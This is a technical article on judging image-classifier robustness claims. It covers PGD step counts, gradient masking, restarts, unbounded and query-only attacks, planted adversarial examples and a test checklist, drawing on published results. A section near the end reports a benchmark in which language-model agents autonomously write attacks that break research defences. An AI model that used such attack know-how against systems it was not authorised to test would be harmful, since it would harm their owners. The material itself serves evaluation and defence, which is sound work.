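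*Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) replaced ReLU with a smooth function in ResNet-50, trained the network on adversarial examples and attacked it on ImageNet with ε at 4/255. Each step moved a pixel value by 1/255, so crossing the allowed interval from end to end took eight steps. Accuracy was 48.7% after 5 steps, 43.7% after 10, 42.7% after 50 and 42.3% after 200. It fell 5.0 points between 5 and 10 steps, when the attack became long enough to cross the interval, and only 1.4 points over the next 190.

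In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) ran a longer test on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained partly on adversarial examples saved from earlier rounds of training. Accuracy was 52.23% at 40 attack steps, 52.13% at 200, and 52.10% at both 500 and 1,000. The last 960 steps caused only 13 more errors on the 10,000 test images.

Other adversarially trained networks behave similarly. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (*Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average*, 2021) averaged a network's weights over the course of training and tested the resulting network against attacks of up to 1,000 steps. Xie and Yuille (*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, 2019) used up to 2,000 steps on ImageNet, with a large perturbation bound of 16/255 and attacks that targeted a randomly chosen wrong class.

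| Source | Images and bound | Shorter attack | Longer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahdi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 52.23% at 40 steps | 52.10% at 1,000 |
| Hwang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 58.23% at 20 steps | 58.13% at 1,000 |
| Hwang and colleagues | SVHN, 8/255 | 61.48% at 20 steps | 60.42% at 1,000 |
| Xie and colleagues | ImageNet, 4/255 | 42.7% at 50 steps | 42.3% at 200 |
| Xie and Yuille | ImageNet, 16/255 | 39.5% at 500 steps | 39.0% at 2,000 |

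The largest fall in accuracy in the table is 1.06 points, when the number of steps increased fiftyfold. The table covers only a few networks, and most of their designers ran the test to show that a new method passed it. Still, the results show that accuracy can level off early on both small and large images, even with a large perturbation bound.

No universal number of steps exists by which accuracy should stop falling. Carlini and colleagues say the number needed is generally proportional to the perturbation bound and inversely proportional to the step size. Croce and Hein tried fixed step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100 for ordinary PGD with momentum. At ε/100, a pixel value takes 200 steps to cross its interval, which is 2ε wide, so it would not be surprising if accuracy were still falling at step 100, even with a perfect gradient.

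Accuracy can stop falling with more steps and still be above the true figure. When Mahdi and colleagues ran the attack for 40 steps from each of 20 random starting points, accuracy fell to 51.82%, lower than after 1,000 steps from one start. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 49.79% on their paper's main network, which came from a separate training run.

### What a fall proves

Suppose that accuracy is 45% after 100 steps and 41% after 200. Between those two points the attack found adversarial examples for 4 images in every 100. The longer run did not create them. They existed all along, and the 100-step attack had wrongly counted those images as robust. If R is the true robust accuracy, then R ≤ A(2T), and so

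A(T) − R ≥ A(T) − A(2T).

The accuracy measured with fewer steps is therefore too high by at least the amount it drops with more steps. In the example, 45% is at least 4 points too high.

The 41% figure is probably too high as well. The attack might by coincidence have broken its last vulnerable image at step 200, but further steps would much more likely break more, especially if the most recent drop in accuracy was as large as the one before it.

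A model whose adversarial examples take a lot of computation to find still has them, so the number of attack steps needed does not change its true robust accuracy. A defender could object that real attackers will not run thousands of steps on one image, but Carlini and colleagues reply that there are few realistic situations in which an attacker can run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. Requiring many PGD steps is also weak protection because someone may later find a faster method.

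### A search close to chance

PGD uses only the sign of each derivative, so a tiny, meaningless derivative moves a pixel value as far as a large, reliable one. With a poor gradient, the attack still takes full-sized steps, but in directions that have little to do with where the adversarial examples are.

A selection that jumps can have this effect, because a step of ordinary size may change many winners at once, and the next gradient then describes a different set. The image wanders through the permitted region, and the attack succeeds if it happens to land on an adversarial example. A longer run visits more places and so has more chances. (If the gradient is exactly zero, the image does not move at all and the curve is flat, which is one way in which the step test can deceive.)

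A simple model shows what the accuracy curve might look like. Let 10% of the test images be truly robust. Another 50% are classified correctly but have adversarial examples, and the network gets the remaining 40% wrong without any attack. Suppose that each attack step has the same probability p of breaking a given vulnerable image, independently of the steps before it. The chance that the image survives T steps is (1 − p)ᵀ, so

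A(T) = 10% + 50% · (1 − p)ᵀ.

| Probability per step | 40 steps | 400 steps | 4,000 steps | 40,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 58.0% | 43.5% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.0001 | 59.8% | 58.0% | 43.5% | 10.9% |

True robust accuracy is 10% in every case. An evaluator who stopped at 40 steps in the first case would report 58.0%, which is 48 points too high. When success is ten times rarer, accuracy takes ten times as many steps to fall but still ends at 10%.

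If the attack were instead a directed search on the same images, with the gradient leading to every adversarial example within 20 steps, accuracy would be 10% at step 20 and stay there. Both models have the same adversarial examples, so the shape of the curve depends only on how the attack finds them.

These numbers are hypothetical. Real attack steps are not independent, since each starts where the last one ended, and an attack can get stuck at a point from which it never succeeds. Images also differ in how hard they are to attack. Pure chance would probably succeed far less often than once in a thousand steps, since Carlini and colleagues suggest a few hundred thousand samples per image when they recommend testing a model with random noise alone. A success probability of 0.001 per step is more like what a slightly helpful gradient would give.

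### Adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet

Adversarial logit pairing is the best-known defence that failed under a longer attack. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed it in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* to extend adversarial training to ImageNet, which has much larger images than CIFAR-10 and a thousand classes. They trained the network on each image together with an adversarial version of it, and also penalised the squared difference between the two sets of logits. This pushes the network to produce similar logits for both images, not just the same label.

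The gains on small images were modest. Accuracy under attack rose from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN. On ImageNet, with a perturbation bound of 16/255, it rose from 3.9% with adversarial training alone to 27.9%. Kannan and colleagues described this as the state of the art for white-box attacks on ImageNet.

All the ImageNet attacks were targeted, meaning that the attacker tries to make the network output one particular wrong class. Targeted attacks were used because ImageNet has many near-identical classes, such as similar breeds of dog, and mistaking one for another is little evidence about security. The test used eight attacks, each with at most 10 steps and a change of at most 2 levels per pixel value per step. A pixel value could therefore move at most 20 levels in total, so an attack that started at a random point could not cross the permitted interval, which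 is 32 levels wide.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the network released with the published code, using the attack that came with it. Accuracy became significantly worse when they raised the number of steps from the default 20 to 100, though they don't give the figure. They then wrote their own standard PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, or until it converged. Under this attack, the network classified 0.6% of the images correctly and assigned 98.6% to the attack's target class. When any wrong class counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%.

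An ordinary network with no defence also had roughly 0% accuracy at that bound. Engstrom and colleagues tracked the loss at each step for individual images and found that the attack generally needed more steps on the defended network, but still succeeded. They also plotted the loss around test images, in the direction of the gradient's sign and in a random direction. Logit pairing sometimes made this surface lower and bumpier close to the original image, which would make it harder for a gradient attack to get started.

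The designers of the defence acknowledged this result in private correspondence. They added that the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released and were still investigating. The 27.9% and 0.6% figures therefore belong to different networks, and the gap between them does not measure how far one network's accuracy fell.

Xie and Yuille made that measurement on a network they trained with the original paper's settings. It classified 38.1% of images correctly after a 10-step attack and 2.1% after 2,000 steps, so at least 94% of the images that survived the short attack had an adversarial example that it missed. The original network may have differed in some respects, but the published settings produce a network that passes a 10-step test and fails a long one.

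They then varied the training settings one at a time. Most made little difference, but the strength of the attack used in training mattered a lot. A network trained against 10-step attacks had 47.3% accuracy under a 10-step test attack and 3.3% under a 2,000-step one. A network trained against 30-step attacks had 48.8% and 23.0%. An evaluator who stopped at 10 steps would have seen a gap of only 1.5 points between two networks that were nearly 20 points apart under the longer attack.

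Even the better of these networks was still losing accuracy at 2,000 steps. Xie and Yuille traced this to batch normalization, a common operation that rescales a network's internal values using averages taken over many images. Adversarial and unaltered images had clearly different averages, and logit pairing trains on a mixture of both. Engstrom and colleagues had already criticized logit pairing for including unaltered images in its training objective, since the method of Mądry and colleagues trains only on adversarial ones.

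Several changes made the curve level off. Without the logit penalty, training on the mixture gave 20.9% accuracy at 2,000 steps. Leaving out the unaltered images raised this to 39.2%. Keeping the mixture but computing separate averages for the two kinds of image gave 38.3%, or 35.3% with logit pairing. Group normalization, which computes its averages within each image, gave the 39.0% in the table above. With a perturbation bound of 8/255 instead of 16/255, the problem did not appear.

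Neither a pooling layer nor a component added to obstruct the gradient therefore caused the falling curve. The step test still showed that the accuracy figure was inflated, but finding out why took a series of separate training experiments.

### Slow convergence without a defence

Accuracy can keep falling for a while as an attack takes more steps, even when nobody has tried to defend the network. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a 28-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, which they steadily strengthened during training. They attacked it with PGD within a Euclidean bound of 0.5. After 5 steps, its accuracy was 7.11%, compared with 0.12% for the same architecture trained without weight decay. After 100 steps, its accuracy was below 0.1%, so the apparent advantage had disappeared.

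This attack already used smooth substitutes for the network's non-differentiable operations and corrected for gradients that vanish when the loss is near zero, so neither problem explains the slow start. The gradient led to adversarial examples, but each step made less progress. Lee and Chandrakasan sped the attack up by choosing a better starting point. They used two gradient computations to estimate the direction in which the gradient changes fastest, then started from a point in that direction instead of a random one. Three attack steps from there lowered accuracy to 4.82%, further than five steps from a random start. A related method, also using five gradient computations in total, lowered it to 3.60%.

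A difference of seven points can change the conclusion of a comparison. In another of their experiments, they repeatedly removed weights from a network and retrained it with weight decay. Its accuracy under the ordinary attack rose by 3.5 points, which would suggest that removing weights makes a network more robust. Under the improved attack, the gain was less than 0.4 points.

The curve for the weight-decay network flattens close to zero within 100 steps. Such slow convergence is a problem mainly for evaluators who use very few steps. They may be tempted to do so with large networks, because each step requires a full forward and backward pass through the model. Masking can stretch the fall over thousands of steps, but if the attack stops early, the two curves look much the same.

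### The doubling rule

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success against the number of steps, on at least a few images, to check that the curve reaches a plateau. They also recommend doubling the chosen number of steps to check that the attack does not succeed more often. If it does, the attack has not converged and needs more steps.

"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" says that a white-box attack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet should converge within 100 or 1,000 steps when each pixel value can change by at most 8/255 and each step is 1/255. Attacks that only query the model often need far more steps, and over 100,000 queries is not unusual. The paper also cites a white-box attack that needed a million steps.

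The rule works well when the chosen number of steps is already large, but it is much less sensitive when the number is small. In the chance-search model with p = 0.001, doubling from 40 to 80 steps lowers accuracy by only 1.9 points, although the 40-step figure is 48 points too high. With p = 0.0001, accuracy falls by 0.2 points, or two images in a thousand. Many evaluators would call either result a plateau.

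Continuing to double the number of steps is more informative. In the same model, with p = 0.001, successive doublings from 40 to 1,280 steps lower accuracy by 1.9, 3.6, 6.3, 9.9 and 12.5 points, each drop larger than the last. The drops begin to shrink only after the attack has broken about half of the vulnerable images, which takes 693 steps. In the network of Xie and colleagues, the drops shrink from the start. Accuracy falls by 5.0 points between 5 and 10 steps, 1.0 point between 10 and 50, and 0.4 points between 50 and 200. A small drop is reassuring if it follows larger ones, but not if it is the first one measured or if the next one is bigger.

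Checking a result with a longer attack takes a manageable amount of computation. A 40-step attack on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes 400,000 gradient computations and a 4,000-step attack takes 40 million, but the long attack does not have to cover the whole test set. Because both attacks use the same images and starting points, every additional image that the long attack breaks is one that the short attack wrongly counted as robust. A few hundred images are enough to reveal a large overestimate of robust accuracy.

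### Long attacks on pooling alone

The ideal experiment would train two networks that differ only in their pooling and attack both with thousands of steps, but no published study seems to have done this. The comparisons in *Pool Me Wisely* and *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling* do not show how accuracy changes with the number of steps.

The closest experiment is by Xu and colleagues, who adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and changed only the last pooling operation, which passes the image features to the classifier. Under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, the network kept 53.50% accuracy with average pooling and 53.29% with max pooling. The gap was wider in versions of the network whose last pooling covers a larger grid of values. Average pooling led by 2.50 points (55.37% against 52.87%) in one version, and by 4.79 points (54.96% against 50.17%) in another that keeps the grid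 large through most of the network.

Part of that lead comes from ordinary accuracy, since the max-pooling versions were also 3 to 4 points worse on unaltered images. Gradient masking by the maximum would shrink the lead by making max pooling look more robust than it is. There is no sign of that in these results, but they can't rule it out because the comparison stops at 20 steps. For the standard network with average pooling, Xu and colleagues also report 53.37% accuracy at 50 steps and 49.71% under AutoAttack. If the max-pooling version's accuracy fell much further under the same attacks, the 20-step figures would have hidden a real difference.

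Indirect evidence suggests that an ordinary max-pooling layer does not by itself keep accuracy falling as attack steps increase. The ResNet-50 that Xie and colleagues tested has such a layer, yet its accuracy had nearly levelled off by 50 steps. They left that layer unchanged when they smoothed the rest of the network because they considered it rare in modern architectures. The rarity of max pooling may also explain why nobody has run the longer comparison. However, a single layer near the input is a mild test, and the result is only weak evidence about networks that select winners in every layer or sort the predictions at the end.

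## When the step test misleads, and which tests to add

The step test can mislead because accuracy may keep falling even when the gradient is good, or level off even when many of the surviving images have adversarial examples. False alarms are fairly easy to rule out. A flat curve on a vulnerable model is more dangerous because the curve looks normal, so evaluators need other tests to detect the problem.

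### False alarms

A step size that is too small for the perturbation bound can cause a false alarm for gradient masking, because the attack may end before pixel values have moved across their permitted ranges. To check, an evaluator can rerun the attack with steps ten or twenty times larger. If accuracy levels off within a few dozen steps, at or below the lowest accuracy reached with the small steps, the step size explains the slow fall. If accuracy keeps falling at several step sizes, masking becomes more likely.

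A few late failures are also normal. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, attacked an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet with steps of ε/4 and needed a median of three steps per image. On defended networks, most of the images that PGD broke also took relatively few steps, but some took thousands. A handful of extra images breaking between 1,000 and 2,000 steps is therefore weak evidence of masking.

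Randomised models can cause a more serious false alarm. Suppose a classifier draws fresh random numbers on every evaluation and mislabels a particular unaltered image 1% of the time. An attack that checks the label at every step and stops at the first error has a 63% chance of counting this image as broken within 100 steps and a 99.996% chance within 1,000, even if it never changes a pixel. The accuracy curve then looks like the one from the chance-search model, but the attack has found no adversarial example, so the fall in accuracy does not prove that the shorter attack missed one.

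As a control, the evaluator can classify each unaltered image as many times as the attack queried the model; any errors are due to chance. The evaluator can also take each image the attack returns, classify it another hundred times, and count a success only if most of the answers are wrong. Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the randomness to a single value and checking that the attack succeeds on the resulting deterministic model. If the attack still fails, something other than the randomness stopped it.

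### Zero gradients in ballot readers

If the gradient is exactly zero at the starting image, PGD never moves, and the accuracy curve is flat however long the attack runs.

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found such gradients in undefended networks. They trained six models to tell filled bubbles from empty ones in 40-by-50-pixel images from scanned US ballots. They then ran Auto-PGD on 1,000 images that each model classified correctly, with bounds from 4/255 to 255/255. The largest bound lets an attacker turn any image into any other, so accuracy should be zero, but a ResNet-20 trained on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles kept 100% accuracy.

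The cause was rounding, as in the network whose logits Croce and Hein rescaled. For one image, a ResNet-20 produced logits of 49.2 for the correct class and −48.6 for the other. To turn these into probabilities, the software takes their exponentials, about 2.4 × 10²¹ and 8.0 × 10⁻²², and divides each by their sum. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding the second number to the first doesn't change it, so the probabilities come out as exactly 1 and 0, and every term in the gradient of the cross-entropy is zero. A similar-looking image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 had a usable gradient.

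Mahmood and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy with the difference between the two logits, which involves no exponentials. The table shows accuracy under both losses. The training data for some networks also included borderline marks.

| Network | Loss | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles only | cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles only | logit difference | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
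| ResNet-20, with borderline marks | cross-entropy | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, with borderline marks | logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, with borderline marks | cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, with borderline marks | logit difference | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |

When the attack used cross-entropy loss, the accuracy of VGG-16, another standard image classifier, rose from 0% to 45.3% as the bound grew from 64/255 to 255/255. That can't happen if the attack works, since a larger bound permits every image that a smaller one does. The ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles kept 100% accuracy at 8/255 under both losses, so its useless gradient may not have hidden any adversarial examples at that bound. In the ResNet-20 trained with borderline marks, a useless gradient hid adversarial examples for 30% of the images.

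### Attacks that go round in circles

PGD with a fixed step size and no momentum computes its next image from the current one alone. If the model is deterministic and the attack returns to an image it has already visited, it will repeat the same steps for the rest of the run.

Doldo and colleagues found that this happens often at the edge of the permitted region. For example, the nearest adversarial example may lie just outside the bound. The gradient points towards it, but each step overshoots sideways and the next one reverses it. In one run on a CIFAR-10 network from RobustBench, PGD ended up alternating between two images. The signs of successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.7. Since every sign was +1 or −1, about 15% of the 3,072 pixel values changed direction at each step, while the rest stayed at the limits of their intervals.

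They used this behaviour to save computation. Their version of PGD stores a short code for every image it visits and stops when a code repeats. It gives the same adversarial accuracy as the full run, often with about a tenth of the steps on ImageNet networks.

Once the attack is cycling on every surviving image, more steps cannot lower accuracy, so the plateau does not show whether another starting point or step size would succeed. Doldo and colleagues associate cycles with robust images, but a cycle proves only that that particular run will fail. Auto-PGD uses momentum and shrinking steps partly to avoid cycles. In their comparisons it often did no better than fixed-step PGD, so cycling probably makes PGD miss few adversarial examples in ordinary adversarially trained networks.

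### Starting points that all fail

An attack can also get stuck at a local maximum of the loss, even though a higher maximum elsewhere within the bound would change the classification. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) found this with two methods that are related to adversarial logit pairing but need less computation. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of pairs of unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The paper's attacks used 1,000 MNIST digits and a bound of 76.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, which equals the usual 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

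| Training method | 40 steps of 2.55, one start | 200 steps of 50, one start | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

With the default settings, the attack in the first column can move a pixel value by at most 102 levels in total, but the permitted interval is 153 levels wide. More and larger steps lowered the accuracy of clean logit pairing to 29.1%. Restarts alone accounted for the remaining drop of 25 percentage points.

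Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss of all 10,000 runs for individual images. For some images, only a good starting point led to a loss above −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. Above that value, the correct class has a probability below 10%, so at least one of the other nine digits must be more probable. If one start in 1,000 succeeds on an image, ten starts will all fail 99% of the time, while 10,000 starts will almost certainly include a success. Carlini and colleagues mention that using at least ten starts was effective in earlier work, but ten would be far too few for such an image.

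Ten thousand runs of 200 steps take two million gradient computations per image, so this search is practical only on small networks or a small sample of surviving images. The adversarially trained network also lost 4.7 points of accuracy to the restarts, so some loss is normal.

### Attacks with no effective bound

The simplest companion test is to raise the bound until the attacker can make any change to the image. At ε = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, Carlini and colleagues note, an attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey. A deterministic classifier then gives them all the same label, so its accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%. At ε = 1 the attacker can replace the image with one of another class, and accuracy should be zero unless the classifier gives every input the same label. If accuracy stays above these limits, the attack is faulty. The ballot networks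 fail this test under cross-entropy.

Plotting accuracy at several bounds gives more information, since any rise in accuracy as the bound grows also reveals a fault. The evaluator has to scale the step size with the bound, because an attack tuned for 8/255 may not have enough steps to cross a much larger region.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) applied the unbounded test to six published defended networks, five of them from RobustBench. Auto-PGD failed on at least two of the ten images checked for every network, and the paper concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. That conclusion seems too strong, because an unbounded attack can get stuck in a flat region far outside the 8/255 bound, and this has little bearing on whether the attack works inside the bound. The paper also did not report a stronger attack that lowered these networks' accuracy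 at 8/255. The failures are a reason to try other losses and starting points, but they do not establish that the accuracy figures are wrong.

### Query-only attacks and random noise

An attack that uses the gradient has more information than one that only queries the model, so it should succeed more often and break almost every image that the query-only attack breaks. If it doesn't, the gradient is probably masked.

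*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) gives examples of both the normal and the suspicious pattern. In the normal case, an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 53% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack that estimated gradients from the model's outputs, but only 42% under standard PGD.

They then placed a small denoising network in front of an undefended ResNet-18. They trained only this front end, on adversarial examples, for at most one pass through the data with tiny updates. The front end barely changes the image and is fully differentiable. On a sample of 500 images at 8/255, the combined network kept 88% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD with five restarts and 75% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks. Square Attack, which only queries the model, reduced accuracy to 1%, and BPDA, which treated the front end as if it returned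 the image unchanged, reduced it to 0%.

Randomness can make this comparison misleading. When Boytsov and colleagues combined three such networks and used one at random for each evaluation, accuracy under Square Attack rose from 1% to 74%. Three ordinary ResNet-18 networks without the front ends kept 76% under Square Attack, so the front ends were not responsible for the gain. PGD cut that ordinary ensemble to 2%. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that increase the loss. It probably fails here because each query may go to a different network, so a change can seem to increase the loss when the difference comes from the switch in networks.

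The discrepancy was largest when they added front ends to classifiers already adversarially trained at 2/255. The gradient column below includes every AutoAttack gradient attack they ran, and the next column adds Square Attack. For the last column, they computed adversarial examples on a classifier without its front end and tested them on the complete model.

| Model | No attack | Gradient attacks | With Square Attack | Transfer attack |
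|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network with front end | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Random ensemble of three | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

The ensemble's accuracy under AutoAttack was therefore at least 72.6 points too high. Sampling error cannot explain the gap, since the 99% confidence intervals extend only 2.5 and 3.6 points on either side. AutoAttack's settings for randomised models would not have helped, because they leave out Square Attack. Fixing the random choice would let an evaluator attack a single network, on which Square Attack exposes the problem. Boytsov and colleagues found that accuracy did not reach zero at ε = 1, so the unbounded test would also have indicated a problem.

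Square Attack uses the model's confidence in each class, so it has no signal to guide its search if the model returns only a vote or a label. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggest adding an attack that needs only the label. One example is the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image in a wrong class and moves along the border between classes towards the original. It is slow, but defences have fewer ways of accidentally blocking it.

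Testing random noise within the bound is the weakest check, but also the one gradient masking is least likely to mislead. If it finds an adversarial example for an image that survived PGD, the PGD attack needs fixing. Finding none is only weak evidence of robustness, because adversarial examples may occupy a tiny part of the permitted region.

### Loss surfaces and steps to first failure

A plot of the loss around an image can help explain why an attack fails. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss over the plane spanned by two random directions, each of which moves every pixel up or down by the same amount. For networks trained with logit pairing, the loss often had many separate peaks, which is consistent with attacks on these networks needing a good starting point. Completely flat areas would suggest a zero gradient.

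Such a plot cannot measure robustness. It covers only a two-dimensional plane, while an MNIST digit has 784 pixel values, so an adversarial example may lie outside that plane. A smooth surface may also slope towards a wrong class.

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) examined whether measurements taken along the attack's path are more useful. He trained three copies of a small network with two max-pooling layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One received ordinary training, and the others received adversarial training with bounds of 0.1 and 0.2. He then recorded 20 steps of PGD at a bound of 0.1 on 3,000 correctly classified images per network.

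The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, and their mean final losses differed by only 0.052. The average cosine similarity between successive gradients at the start was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The second network was much more robust at a bound of 0.2, with 68.24% accuracy compared with 8.35% for the first, so a steadier gradient direction was not a sign of greater robustness.

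Durgule found that the number of steps before the first misclassification separated the networks most clearly. The undefended network usually failed at the first step, the one trained at 0.1 failed at widely varying steps, and the one trained at 0.2 often made no errors in all 20.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because Durgule recorded the paths at a bound of 0.1, where the two adversarially trained networks had almost the same accuracy (72.98% and 75.26%). Similar loss curves are unsurprising at that bound, and the 60-point gap exists only at 0.2. Steps to first failure also contain the same information as a step-test curve that counts each image as broken from its first misclassification, because the curve's drop at each step is the number of images that first fail there. Recording the step for each image is still useful because it identifies the late failures that an evaluator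 should examine.

### Planting adversarial examples

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a more direct test of the attack. They alter the network so that adversarial examples certainly exist, then check whether the attack finds one. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Keep every layer of the network except the last, so that any masking in those layers remains.
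2. Sample random points well inside the permitted region and others at its edge, at distance ε from the image.
3. Train a new last layer to put the inner points, including the image itself, in one class and the edge points in another. Skip the image if the layer cannot separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on this new network.

Every edge point is an adversarial example by construction, so an attack that finds none is too weak to support a claim about the original network. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer to keep its logits in the original range, because very large or small logits alone can make an attack fail. As a control, they sample roughly as many random points as the attack makes queries. If random sampling succeeds as often as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative.

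Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published, peer-reviewed defences, and the original evaluations of 11 failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of these 11. Zimmermann and colleagues found serious problems in the evaluations of the other two and broke both defences with stronger attacks, which passed the test.

If a defence includes a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, the attack has to pass two versions of the test. It must find planted examples that the detector accepts in one version and examples that the detector rejects in the other. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one version by luck but should not pass both.

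The test works with any kind of attack. It leaves masking in an inner pooling layer in place, but it may remove masking at the end of the model because it replaces the last layer. For a method that combines final predictions by sorting, such as CrossMax, the evaluator has to build a version that keeps the sorting step. Passing the test does not prove that the attack is strong enough, because planted examples may be easier to find than natural ones.

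### Six indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues turned the common failures into six measurements, most of which an evaluator can compute from the attack itself.

| Indicator | When it gives a warning | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the software cannot compute it | Use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by at least 10% on average at random points very close to the image | Average the gradient, as in EoT |
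| Silent success | The last image is not adversarial, but an earlier one was | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimization | The loss is still improving noticeably at the end | Take more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The attack works on a stand-in model but not on the real one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a bound | Change the loss |

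Silent success comes from a bug that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries. The code returned the last image even if an earlier one had fooled the model.

The indicator for incomplete optimization is closest to the step test. Pintor and colleagues use a loss that the attack tries to lower. Let L̂(t) be the lowest loss that the attack has found in its first t steps, and let n be the total number of steps. They compute

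D = |L̂(n) − L̂(n − 10)| / (max L̂ − min L̂),

which is the improvement over the last 10 steps as a share of the improvement over the whole run. If D is at least 1%, the attack on that image has not finished. For example, if the lowest loss starts at 2.00, reaches 0.50 at step 90 and ends at 0.47 at step 100, then D = 0.03/1.53, or about 2%, and the evaluator should continue.

This indicator takes one run instead of several, and it can detect progress on an image before the label changes. It works poorly when the search is close to random. If every step gave an unrelated random loss, the lowest of 100 values would fall among the last ten only 10% of the time, and the lowest of 1,000 only 1%. The indicator would mark at least 90% of images as finished, although a longer search might still succeed. The check for unstable predictions is more likely to detect this kind of masking.

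Pintor and colleagues used the indicators to repair the attacks on seven defences, with 100 images for each.

| Defence | Original attack | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48% | 0% |
| One detector from "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" | 77% | 1% |
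| JPEG compression | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection (a detector) | 75% | 3% |

They chose most of these defences because earlier work had already shown that the original evaluations were wrong, so the table does not show how common such errors are. No indicator gave a warning for an undefended network with 0% accuracy or an adversarially trained one with 48%. For k-winners-take-all, the loss was unstable around all ten images they checked, but only 11% of the images triggered the warning for incomplete optimization. Some warnings remained after they repaired the attack, so even the 9% accuracy it left may be too high.

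The results also show that no single loss is reliable. Against defensive distillation, Auto-PGD left accuracy at 99% with cross-entropy and at 0% with a loss based on differences between logits. Against the detector from "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", it left accuracy at 3% with cross-entropy and at 68% with the logit-based loss.

Some researchers now run a fixed set of such checks as a masking audit. Friedewald, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *When Normalization Selects the Sign*, audited a simulated quantum classifier that detects false measurements in a power grid. For one example in each of 50 combinations of model and random seed, they required that:

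- PGD with a very large bound succeeds;
- an attack without gradients does not reach a higher loss than PGD;
- the reported loss never falls as the bound grows;
- PGD reaches a higher loss than a random change.

All 50 combinations passed all four checks, but the audit was mild, as it examined one example at a time and used attacks without random restarts. The check on the reported loss could hardly fail, because Friedewald and colleagues kept the strongest result from smaller bounds when they moved to a larger one. When they ran PGD separately at each bound, the full model's loss rose steadily in nine of ten seeds. They state that passing is not evidence of worst-case robustness.

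### Adaptive attacks by AI agents

A program can run most of these tests automatically. Designing an attack for a particular defence is harder, because someone has to work out which component stops the standard attack and how to get around it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models could do this on their own, given the defences' code. Their agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. An agent with a stronger language model broke fewer of the exercises (54%) but more of the real defences (21%).

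The model that did better on real code did worse on the exercises, so success on tidy examples is a poor guide to success on research code. These scores date from March 2025. AI agents have since become much better at long programming tasks, and the success rate on real defences is probably a good deal higher now, but nobody seems to have published newer scores on the benchmark.

### An order for the tests

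The order of the tests matters because some depend on others. The sequence below starts with quick checks that can prevent a long, useless attack. Whenever a step reveals a fault, the earlier steps need to be repeated after the attack is fixed.

1. If the model is randomised, fix its random numbers. Compute the gradient on about ten images and look for zeros, errors and large changes between neighbouring points.
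2. Choose a step size that lets each pixel cross its permitted interval several times, and make the attack keep the first adversarial example it finds. At 8/255, 100 steps of 2/255 are a reasonable start.
3. Raise the bound in stages to 1. Accuracy should never rise and should end at zero. If it doesn't, try another loss.
4. Return to the intended bound and run the step test on a few hundred images. Keep doubling the number of steps, and record when each image first fails.
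5. Attack the survivors from at least ten random starting points, with both cross-entropy and a logit-based loss. If the extra starts break many more images, use hundreds or thousands on a small sample.
6. Run a query-only attack, a label-only attack and random noise on the same images. Examine every image that one of them breaks and the gradient attack does not.
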